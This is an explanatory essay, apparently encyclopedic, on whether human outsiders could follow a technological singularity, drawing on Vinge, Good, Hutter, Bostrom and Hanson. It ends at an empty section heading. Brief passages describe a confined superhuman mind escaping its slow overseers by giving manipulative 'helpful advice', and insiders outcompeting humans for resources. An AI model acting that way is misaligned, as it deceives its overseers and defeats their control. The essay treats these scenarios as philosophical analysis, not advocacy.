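# Inside and outside a technological singularity: whether observers could follow a rapidly self-improving process

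## What the claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier models of the world stop working. Several writers hold that once a self-improving process speeds up enough, people who take no part in it will soon be unable to talk with it, understand it or predict it. They also hold that the minds taking part would notice no break.

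Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Singularity* (1993). In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considered it from the viewpoints of insiders, who are minds taking part in the accelerating process, and outsiders, who are unaccelerated humans watching it. Hutter's insiders are software, such as copies of human brains running on computers, but the term also fits any mind that the process speeds up or improves. In most versions, the process is driven by an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines.

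Hutter quotes a calculation from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, showing how time could pass differently inside and outside the process. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because engineers need two years of work to double it, and that machines take over the job. The machines think at human speed at first and run on the hardware they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the next six months, and the one after that three months. Each doubling still takes two years of the machines' subjective time, but the total calendar time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. After ten doublings, the machines have done twenty years of work and run 1,024 times as fast as at the start. They now do nearly three years of thinking in a day,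 and about a day and a half remains before the four-year mark.

The calculation concerns only speed, not whether faster machines would also think better. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out an infinite result, so no real series would run to its end, but still reserves the unqualified word "singularity" for infinite change in finite time. Vinge's looser sense is more common. In notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge explained that the word draws on the mathematical idea of a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and the idea in physics of a place where the rules profoundly change.

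### Four senses of "following"

To follow a process can mean at least four things:

- keeping pace, which is taking in events at the rate at which they happen;
- holding a conversation, which is putting questions to the insiders and getting answers one can use;
- understanding, which is grasping what the insiders are doing and why, at the time or afterwards, by one's own effort or with the help of an explanation;
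- predicting, which is foreseeing something useful about what the insiders will do or bring about.

People can often follow something in one sense but not in another. No human trader can keep pace with programs that buy and sell in thousandths of a second, but investigators can use the records to work out what happened in a market crash. A historian may understand the Roman senate well but can never speak with its members. A dog can predict a walk when it sees the lead without knowing why its owner was at the office until six.

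An outsider could therefore lose one of the four abilities and keep another, although they depend on each other a little. Someone who cannot keep pace can hold a conversation only if the other side slows down, and someone who can still hold a conversation may be able to ask for a forecast instead of making one. So showing that outsiders could not keep pace is not enough to show that they could not predict, nor is a good forecast evidence that anyone understood the process.

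### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

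That one sentence is the whole account. It appears among recollections of von Neumann's love of gossip and his sense of humour, with nothing about intelligent machines nearby, and Ulam does not say whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam does not indicate how literally to take this meaning. The sentence also does not mention observers. It concerns the end of human affairs in their present form, which somebody might still foresee and understand.

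The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and called it the last invention that people need ever make.

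Vinge's quotation of this passage includes a condition that others often leave out: the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus assumed that people could be far less intelligent than the machine and still have a useful conversation with it. Good was less confident about the other kinds of following. The same paper sets out a theory of how groups of nerve cells work together, which Good expected would partly explain the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine. But later machines would be made by other machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

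Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and emphasized that humans would be unable to understand what followed. By his own account, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His short column on the idea appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and he lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the main passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then have reached a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The world will pass "far beyond our understanding". He thought science-fiction writers could already no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar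 future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Vinge gave the fuller definition in his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He defined the Singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded". He named several routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had normal progress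 in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

Vinge's statements differ on how much of what lies beyond the singularity is hidden. In a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable" past that point. In the notes for the 2005 talk, he described what comes after it as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The difference is large for outsiders, because almost any great upheaval makes the future harder to predict, and it takes a much stronger argument to show that one makes the future completely unknowable.

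Hutter later extended the claim from prediction to conversation, arguing that intelligent exchange between insiders and outsiders would end after a brief period. He also argued that insiders would not notice the speedup if their whole world sped up evenly with them.

### Which definitions concern outsiders

By the late 1990s, writers were using "singularity" in so many senses that people began to sort them. In Brin and colleagues' symposium *Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that writers often treat as one. Verticality is the claim that at some point technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that superhuman artificial intelligence comes into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

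To Bostrom, Vinge seemed to believe all of this but did not make clear how much of it was part of the definition of the singularity. If technology takes off and superhuman machines arrive, but people turn out to have foreseen a fair amount of what comes next, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

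Only Unpredictability is a claim about outsiders. Verticality gives reason to doubt that observers could keep pace, but it describes only a rate of change. Superintelligence compares machines with humans and leaves open how well humans could understand the machines. Even supposing both were true, Bostrom was "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would hold. He pointed out that it is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could have knowledge of the world after the singularity, not just that we have little now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome, since nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

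Bostrom also suggested that unaugmented humans might be unable to grasp what it is like to live as a posthuman, and that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he thought humans might still make useful predictions about many aspects of how posthumans think and behave.

The writer Damien Broderick, another contributor to the same symposium, reported three senses of "singularity" from Anders Sandberg, who has written widely on the human future. "Transcension" is the change of humans into something completely different and unknowable. The "inflexion point" is when progress, following an S-shaped curve, starts to slow. The "prediction horizon" is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens because it has become too weird.

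A historian could mark an inflexion point on a graph without asking what anybody at the time had understood, but a prediction horizon exists only relative to somebody trying to look past it. Sandberg's wording also combines prediction with understanding, and the two may well fail at different times. Transcension is a change in people, and calling it "unknowable" is a further claim. Sandberg thought transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it shuts down inquiry, with many discussions ending at the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. His later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings from the literature, including self-improving technology, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress, which few if any people find plausible. The prediction horizon is the only one of the nine that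 he defined by what somebody can foresee.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself and so happens faster than our linear intuitions suggest. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, which let us predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that improving on human intelligence will produce a future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least that smart, and that the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

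Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that minds able to improve on minds create a feedback loop. The strong claim adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a growing nuclear chain reaction. Progress then speeds up from the time scale of human neurons to that of transistors, and superintelligence follows quickly.

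Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This contradicts strong Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts strong Intelligence Explosion, because progress would have become faster than the old curve predicts.

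Some of this conflict eases once we see that each school concerns a different way of following the process. Under Strong Intelligence Explosion, outsiders could not keep pace, and forecasts that assume the old rate would fail, but someone who held this view could still expect superintelligence at the end. Under Strong Event Horizon, outsiders could not predict what a smarter mind will do. Under Strong Accelerating Change, outsiders could predict when inventions would arrive but would not understand the minds that made them. None of the three covers conversation, which Hutter later discussed at length.

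Some writers deny that a singularity will happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but finds too little support for the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Good ideas generally become harder to find, and between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry sustained Moore's law only by using far more labour and capital while research productivity fell eighteenfold. If Thorstad is right, there will be no such extraordinary growth for outsiders to follow, but we can still ask what they could follow if he is wrong.

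## Vinge's case that the future beyond superhuman minds is closed to us

In his 1993 essay, Vinge uses speed to argue that our old models of the world will fail, and quality of mind to argue that people could not understand the world that follows.

### From faster simulation to discarded models

Vinge's argument about speed starts with natural selection. He treats it as a slow way of solving problems, in which "the world acts as its own simulator". In a cooling climate, some animals are born with thicker coats, and natural selection takes generations to test whether the coats help. A person can imagine a cold night and sew a coat before it comes. Vinge says that by asking "what if" in our heads, we solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can.

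Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of human thought as human thought is ahead of evolution. They could work on making better minds, so each new generation might arrive sooner than the last. Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. He concluded that people would have to discard their models of the world, because they had formed those models when nothing thought faster than a human.

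Vinge repeated this reasoning in 1998, in a reply to Bostrom that the economist Robin Hanson quoted on an email list. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, and thought history was evidence against this. Over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, progress sped up greatly although brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computers became far faster, but world economic growth hardly sped up. A defender of Vinge could answer that the computers of 1998 were still too crude to replace human thought, so their speed did not yet matter. That answer is reasonable but leaves open how large any future speedup would be. Vinge was also extrapolating from a single past case, the change from evolution to human thought.

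In his replies to the symposium on his work that year, Vinge described how the argument could fail. Under a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount, and progress would level off however fast the machines became. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true. He would bet on it if engineers kept to deterministic methods, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to methods more like those of biology. Engineers now train the most powerful AI systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, which is close to the second approach.

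Vinge also thought that the change might be very quick. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he discussed a "hard take-off" lasting about a hundred hours. He found the prospect frightening, though he said that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought it very unlikely. He again pointed to the rise of humans to explain why he took it seriously. Stone Age hunters learned new ways to hunt far faster than their prey could evolve defences, and must have seemed unnaturally quick to the local animals. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, malicious software that he remembered reaching nearly every vulnerable computer in the world within about twenty minutes.

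Speed alone, however, would not stop outsiders from reading the records afterwards and understanding what had happened.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge separated speed from quality of mind when he discussed whether people could confine a superhuman machine. He asked the reader to imagine being locked at home with only limited data links to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. Vinge called a mind that is human except for its speed weakly superhuman. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of subjective time at that speed ratio.

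A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind than a human one. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he illustrated the difference with a dog. If a dog's mind ran a million times faster, it would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours. Vinge asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" His answer is evidently no, though he added that the result might differ if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

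Only strong superhumanity supports a barrier to understanding. A weakly superhuman mind has human thoughts, and outsiders struggle to follow it only because it has so many. If a mathematician's mind ran a thousand times faster, human colleagues might need months to read what it wrote in a day, but each step would be one that a human could have taken. With enough time and enough readers, they would catch up. The dog would not catch up in a thousand years, because more time would not give it the ability to understand human thoughts. If strongly superhuman minds stand to us as we stand to dogs, more time to study them would not help outsiders understand them.

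The dog example also creates a difficulty for Vinge's own argument. His argument about speed begins with machines that simulate faster, but the barrier to understanding requires minds that are better in kind, and the example shows that greater speed need not produce such minds. The philosopher Max More raised a similar doubt in the 1998 symposium. In Vinge's summary, More found human-level AI fairly plausible but thought superintelligence a much more remote possibility. Vinge therefore needs a further premise, that fast minds of human quality would soon work out how to rewire minds to make them better in kind. This is not far-fetched, since designing minds is a research problem and humans, unlike dogs, do research. But it is a separate claim, and it is the one More doubted.

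### The goldfish and the opaque wall

Vinge's best-known illustration compares us with goldfish. He gave it most fully to *Wired* in an interview reprinted in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). If a time machine brought Mark Twain, who died in 1910, into the twenty-first century, we could explain our world to him within a day or two, but nobody could explain it meaningfully to a goldfish. People could understand the unexpected consequences of past inventions once they had happened, but Vinge thought that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible".

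Vinge's comparison of Mark Twain with a goldfish is about what each could understand if someone explained it. Twain could not have predicted the internet, but he could have followed an explanation of it, whereas no explanation would help a goldfish. Vinge is therefore claiming that we could not understand the future beyond superhuman minds even if it were explained to us, which is a much stronger claim than that our forecasts will be wrong.

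But the comparison supports the claim only if the gap between us and superhuman minds will be like the gap between a fish and a human, rather than the gap between Twain and us, and that is the point in dispute. Hanson's main objection was that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can.

Vinge never meant that the new world would be unintelligible to everyone. In the 2008 interview with Orban, he recalled talking at a 1982 conference with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said the transition would be smooth and quite clear to those taking part, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge accepted this, saying that his claim about unintelligibility might be correct but moot if people used technology to become more intelligent as the change went on.

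Insiders could then understand the outsiders they had once been, but outsiders could not understand them. In the interview reprinted in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared himself with the fertilised egg he had grown from. He was sure he understood it as well as it had ever understood itself, but bet that it did not understand him very well. He doubted, though, that insiders would feel close to their former selves. In the magazine version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have for its original self.

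Vinge cited the experience of science-fiction writers as a sign that the barrier was near. John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who had published Vinge's early work, once rejected his story about a superhumanly intelligent person, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. By 1993, Vinge was calling the difficulty he had described in *Omni* "an opaque wall across the future".

Fiction is a demanding test of foresight, because a novelist needs scenes, motives and characters readers can sympathise with. A forecaster might be able to say that a civilisation will use far more energy without being able to write a single conversation between its members. In an email discussion of Vinge's idea, Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, observed that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, nor people in 1898 predict 1998. He thought Vinge was worried about something worse than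 wrong predictions, that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Science-fiction writers routinely get the future wrong, and are in trouble only when they cannot project anything. Sullivan himself thought that people could imagine many possibilities and would probably be able to follow an explanation of whichever one came about.

Some writers did try to depict the world after the singularity. Vinge thought Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) was probably the most courageous attempt. It follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s, but Vinge recalled Stross saying that he no longer seriously claimed the last part resembled a post-singularity world.

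### Popper's limit on foreknowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to think that part of the future is closed to us. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that no one can therefore predict the course of history. The second premise rests on logic, since if we could say today exactly what we will discover tomorrow, and on what grounds, we would already have discovered it. Anyone who had foretold the whole theory of relativity in 1890 would have been its discoverer. Popper held that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, and that the same is true of a society of predictors.

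The argument proves that people cannot predict what they will discover, but it leaves open whether they can predict the pace or effects of discovery. A doctor in 1900 knew nothing of penicillin but could have said that a cure for pneumonia would save many lives. Chip makers planned for decades around doublings they did not yet know how to achieve. Popper himself allowed for predictions of what will happen under given conditions, such as those economists make. He ruled out predictions of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects it.

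Popper's argument does not require superhuman minds. It applied equally to the Babylonians, so it cannot explain why the next change should be harder to foresee than earlier ones. It also applies to insiders, who could not say in advance what they themselves would discover. However, it concerns only what a mind can predict about its own results. A teacher can often tell what a pupil will work out next week, and Popper's argument would likewise not prevent an insider from foreseeing what human scientists were about to find, though outsiders are not in a position to foresee the insiders' discoveries.

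Popper's point does support Vinge once we add acceleration. Suppose that new knowledge makes forecasts useless after about thirty years of ordinary progress. If progress became 360 times as fast, outsiders' forecasts would become useless after a month. For insiders whose thinking had sped up by the same factor, that month would contain thirty years of subjective time, so their prediction horizon would seem as far away as ours does to us. The outsiders' horizon would be much closer, but beyond it, as beyond ours, detailed forecasts would fail while some general ones might still hold.

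### Strong and mild forms of the claim

By 1998 Vinge was defending a more modest position than the one that had made him famous. He reduced his idea to two claims: that creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also repeated that nothing had to become infinite.

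Before the symposium, the objection Vinge had met most often was that nobody could build a machine with a mind equal to a human's. The symposium's contributors objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge replied by distinguishing two forms of the claim. The mild form is that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable, while the strong form is that it would be unknowable. He still considered the mild form very credible, but supported the strong form only from intuition. Hanson held that a creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this view. He also acknowledged that several of the reasons he gave for his intuition depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be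 like.

Under the strong form, outsiders can neither understand nor predict anything of importance, even with explanations. Under the mild form, they can understand partially and forecast roughly, but less well than they could for earlier changes. Hanson, a critic, wrote that it was hard to object much to the milder claim of "qualitatively less understandable". He added that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge "for some reason" still liked to use the word.

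Hanson thought the remaining dispute was about timing. He expected most thoughtful people to agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge suggested that a change on that scale could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson considered this a radical claim that few people endorsed, and he complained that Vinge acknowledged that a slower transition was possible but gave no analysis to support the fast one.

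Vinge had also been moving towards Hanson's view of the superhuman mind. He told the symposium that over the previous five or ten years he had found it more and more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no more intelligent than a person. Much of our own thinking is unconscious, and we depend on it without being able to inspect it. A superhuman might be similar, but with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Vinge drew on Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", the theory that a mind consists of many simpler agents working together. The superhuman's internal society would be far more complicated than ours, but the top agent, which makes the decisions, might not seem much deeper than a human.

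Outsiders would have a better chance of following a mind like this. They could probably talk with the conscious part that makes the decisions and understand the reasons it gave. They could not trace how the mind's intuitions arose, but neither could the conscious part, much as a person recognises a friend's face without knowing how.

Vinge did not consistently give up the strong form. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that we may see no sign of other civilisations because they are "so weird there's no way to interact with them", which rules out conversation as well as prediction. In 1998 he thought self-destruction would better explain their absence. But ten years later he told Orban he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" than most people. In an interview quoted by Danaylov (2012), in *The Singularity and Schools*, he said he was still where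 he had been in 1993, and that "singularity" was a very good term for "vast and unknowable change".

Vinge sometimes gave another reason for the word. In a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would not come from us. This argument is weaker than the goldfish comparison, because people can usually learn about things that somebody else invented.

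Hanson objected to the effect of the word "unknowable" as well as to its truth. Like Sandberg, he worried that it would shut down inquiry. He called it a mental block and repeated Sandberg's comparison with believers who end a discussion by calling something the will of God. He added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge did not quite do so, but answered that, despite his intuition, he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like. He said it was fun, and that if the transition was slow enough for people to influence, it was "a matter of life and death" that they do so.

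To give one "possible flavor of unknowability", Vinge attached to the same set of replies a short essay from 1996. In it he pictured a worldwide network of billions of reasoning machines, many with superhuman power, that merge and divide so readily that the boundary between one self and another keeps changing. He wrote that the future was "beyond human knowing" because its major players would be like gods compared to us. But he also thought we could find hints of it in the way bacteria exchange genes and companies absorb the knowledge of failed rivals. Vinge could not have used bacteria and companies as a guide if he had held the strong form of the claim strictly.

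### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge depicts outsiders in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters have spent long periods inside stasis fields, sealed bubbles in which no time passes, and they come out millions of years in the future to find the Earth empty of other people. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the novel implies that the human singularity took place during the interval they skipped. The encyclopedia counts the stasis fields among the devices that writers use to avoid showing minds that are incomprehensible by definition. In other stories, ordinary people or animals witness the change from outside, as do the characters in *Accelerando* who remain recognisably human.

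The people in Vinge's novel were absent during the singularity and everyone else has gone, so they can neither keep pace with it nor talk to anyone who took part. This makes them a poor test of the goldfish comparison, in which a goldfish fails to understand people it can see. The survivors could have been just as puzzled by an event that was easy to understand, because they missed it.

The survivors are not completely ignorant. The one who lived closest to the disappearance knows the most about what came before it. Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, wrote that he first learned of Vinge's concept from the novel. He inferred from what this character knew that the change came from technology that worked like telepathy and joined people into a group mind, rather than from advanced AI.

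## Hutter's case that conversation between inside and outside soon ends

Hutter imagines people who, unlike the survivors in Vinge's novel, are present for the whole singularity and have instruments, and he works out what they would see. His answer depends on where the extra computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers until it becomes computronium, the best computer that physics allows from a given amount of matter. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency.

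### What outsiders see at each stage

An inward explosion relies at first on ordinary factories to build its computers. The insiders supply blueprints for better computers and better machines to build them. Human engineers can help at first, but they think more slowly and less well than the insiders, so their contribution shrinks. Hutter expects that outsiders will quickly be able to do nothing but watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter".

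Outsiders can still learn something by watching. The insiders' affairs soon move too fast to follow live, but for a while outsiders can record them and study the recordings in slow motion, as a biologist does with a hummingbird's wings. The delay between an event and its study keeps growing. Eventually the recording equipment also becomes too slow, and outsiders have only coarse statistical or thermodynamic measurements, such as the computers' power use and heat output. Hutter thinks these might give warning of a physical singularity, but he doubts that outsiders could still connect them with intelligence. He expects the process to look like an interesting event in physics and no longer like a society.

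Outsiders are less certain to lose the ability to record the inside than the ability to understand it live. Hutter assumes that they depend on their own recording technology, but insiders could give them better equipment. Engineers tracking down faults in a computer program also use a recording method that needs less storage. They save the program's starting state and everything that later enters it from outside, then run it again at whatever speed they like. If the inner world were a program of this kind, outsiders with a comparable computer and the insiders' consent could replay it.

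Hutter's doubt about recognising intelligence makes sense for someone who arrived late and found a hot block of matter. People who had built the first machines and talked with the minds in them would at least know where the heat came from. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, was more inclined than Hutter to think that outsiders would notice an explosion. He thought that even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, though he agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

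An outward explosion is dangerous in a different way, because the insiders want the matter that outsiders live on. Hutter expects the two to compete for resources and the outsiders to lose. The outsiders could flee for a time, but the expansion could in theory approach the speed of light, and would then overtake them. Until then, an outward explosion might be easier to follow. If the insiders used the extra computers to run more minds rather than to run the old ones faster, each mind would still think at its former speed, and an outsider could still talk with any of them. Hutter thinks computing today is growing both outward and inward, since people are making more computers and faster ones.

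### How far behind they fall

The earlier schedule, in which each doubling takes two subjective years, shows how the delay grows. Suppose an outsider starts watching a record of the inner world on the first day, played so that one inside year takes one outside year to watch.

| Doublings completed | Speed ratio | Outside years passed | Inside years passed | Years of record still to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
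| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 40 | 36 |

The viewer keeps up for the first two years but is 16 years behind after ten doublings. From then on, each doubling adds almost exactly two years to the backlog and takes almost no time outside. After twenty doublings, the next one takes a minute outside. Once the inside runs a million times faster than the outside, 114 years pass inside during each outside hour.

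Yudkowsky meant the schedule as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he said that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever, or assuming that the machines would have exactly human abilities. He considered the schedule pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. Chalmers (2010) noted in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that Yudkowsky's page is now labelled "obsolete" and that his later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends. Any speed ratio above one would still produce a backlog, and the schedule only determines how soon it becomes unmanageable.

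Chalmers also described a version in which each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. In that case, outsiders would become unable to keep up long before the insiders' thoughts became much deeper than theirs.

The table makes the outsiders' position look worse than it is in one respect, because people can learn history faster than it happened. A good book can cover twenty years in a week. Outsiders could also share the work. About six thousand people, each watching a different part of the record around the clock, could get through 16 years of it in a day, although they would then have to tell one another what they had seen. But the table also understates the difficulty, because it follows only one thread of events, and a society of insiders would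 produce as many threads as it had members.

### Why slow speech does not close the gap

The insiders could slow down for the outsiders' benefit. At a speed ratio of a million, a ten-minute telephone call would last 19 subjective years for an insider, but a software mind could leave a slow-running copy of itself on the line. Hutter accepts that insiders might feed outsiders information "at the maximal digestible rate", but argues that this rate is limited because the capacity of a human brain is bounded.

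The ceiling seems to be very low. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and put human information throughput at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. For each task, they counted only the differences that affect the result. In typing, for example, they ignored how hard the keys are hit, because that does not change the text. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits per second.

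Other activities gave similar figures. A listener comfortably following a talk at 160 words a minute takes in about 13 bits per second. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded takes in about 12. The highest figures in the review are 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister describe the gap as largely unexplained.

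At 160 words a minute, an outsider can listen to 9,600 words in an hour. If the inside runs a million times faster than the outside, 114 years pass there during that hour, and the insiders have about 84 words to describe each year. If it runs only a thousand times faster, the hour covers six weeks, which leaves plenty of time to discuss them. If it runs a billion times faster, the insiders have one word for every twelve years.

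Eighty-four words a year is little, but many school histories give less than that to most years of the Roman Empire. An outsider could ask for the most important events or pursue a single subject. Because humans take in words slowly, outsiders would hear about a smaller and smaller share of what happened, but this limit would not force the conversation to end, since the insiders could keep supplying 160 words a minute for as long as they wished. Hutter's conclusion that intelligent interaction becomes "impossible" after a brief period therefore also requires either that the insiders lose interest or that what they have to say can no longer be put into human words at any length. The second possibility is Vinge's goldfish claim, which concerns quality of mind rather than speed.

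Speed does make each word less useful, though. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speakers already share a language, earlier conversations and their surroundings. The words only have to refer to that background and update it. Insiders who had lived another century since the previous conversation would share much less with an outsider, and would have to use more of their 9,600 words to explain the rest.

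The figure of 10 bits per second is open to question. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Those higher rates would be little help to outsiders, because following an explanation is largely a conscious task. Jiang makes the more relevant point that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, which leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of thought that a direct connection to a computer might reach.

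Elon Musk has said that the purpose of his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is a high-bandwidth connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister doubt that an implant would provide one. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Jiang expects implants to bring real gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, and then strongly diminishing returns, because a person still has to form and confirm each thought.

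Even a large gain would not last long against repeated doublings. An implant that let people take in sixteen times as much would make up for four doublings, but in the schedule above only six weeks separate the fifth doubling from the ninth. Zheng and Meister foresee trouble at much lower speeds. They expect people to one day rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, about a hundred times the human rate, and they say humans should then keep off them "just as snails should avoid the highways".

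Hutter also considers whether people could keep up by continuing to add machinery to their brains. He accepts that an augmented brain might explode, but says the explosion would happen in the artificial part, which would eventually make the biological part superfluous. He calls this "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world". On this view, augmentation does not let outsiders follow the process, because those who augment themselves enough become insiders.

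This is reasonable, but it could make the claim true by definition. If everyone who follows the process counts as an insider for that reason, no evidence could show an outsider following it. To avoid this, we have to say in advance which aids an outsider may use. A person who reads a machine-written summary still has an unaccelerated brain, and so remains an outsider in Hutter's sense.

Such aids might be easy to find. Hutter admits that his scenarios are caricatures, and that a real inner world would probably contain faster and slower minds side by side. Six minds, each ten times as fast as the next, could pass a message down from a speed ratio of a million to human speed, and none of them would have to talk with anyone more than ten times slower. The chain would help with translation and waiting, but it would still have to deliver the result at 84 words a year.

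### Whether a compressed society looks like noise

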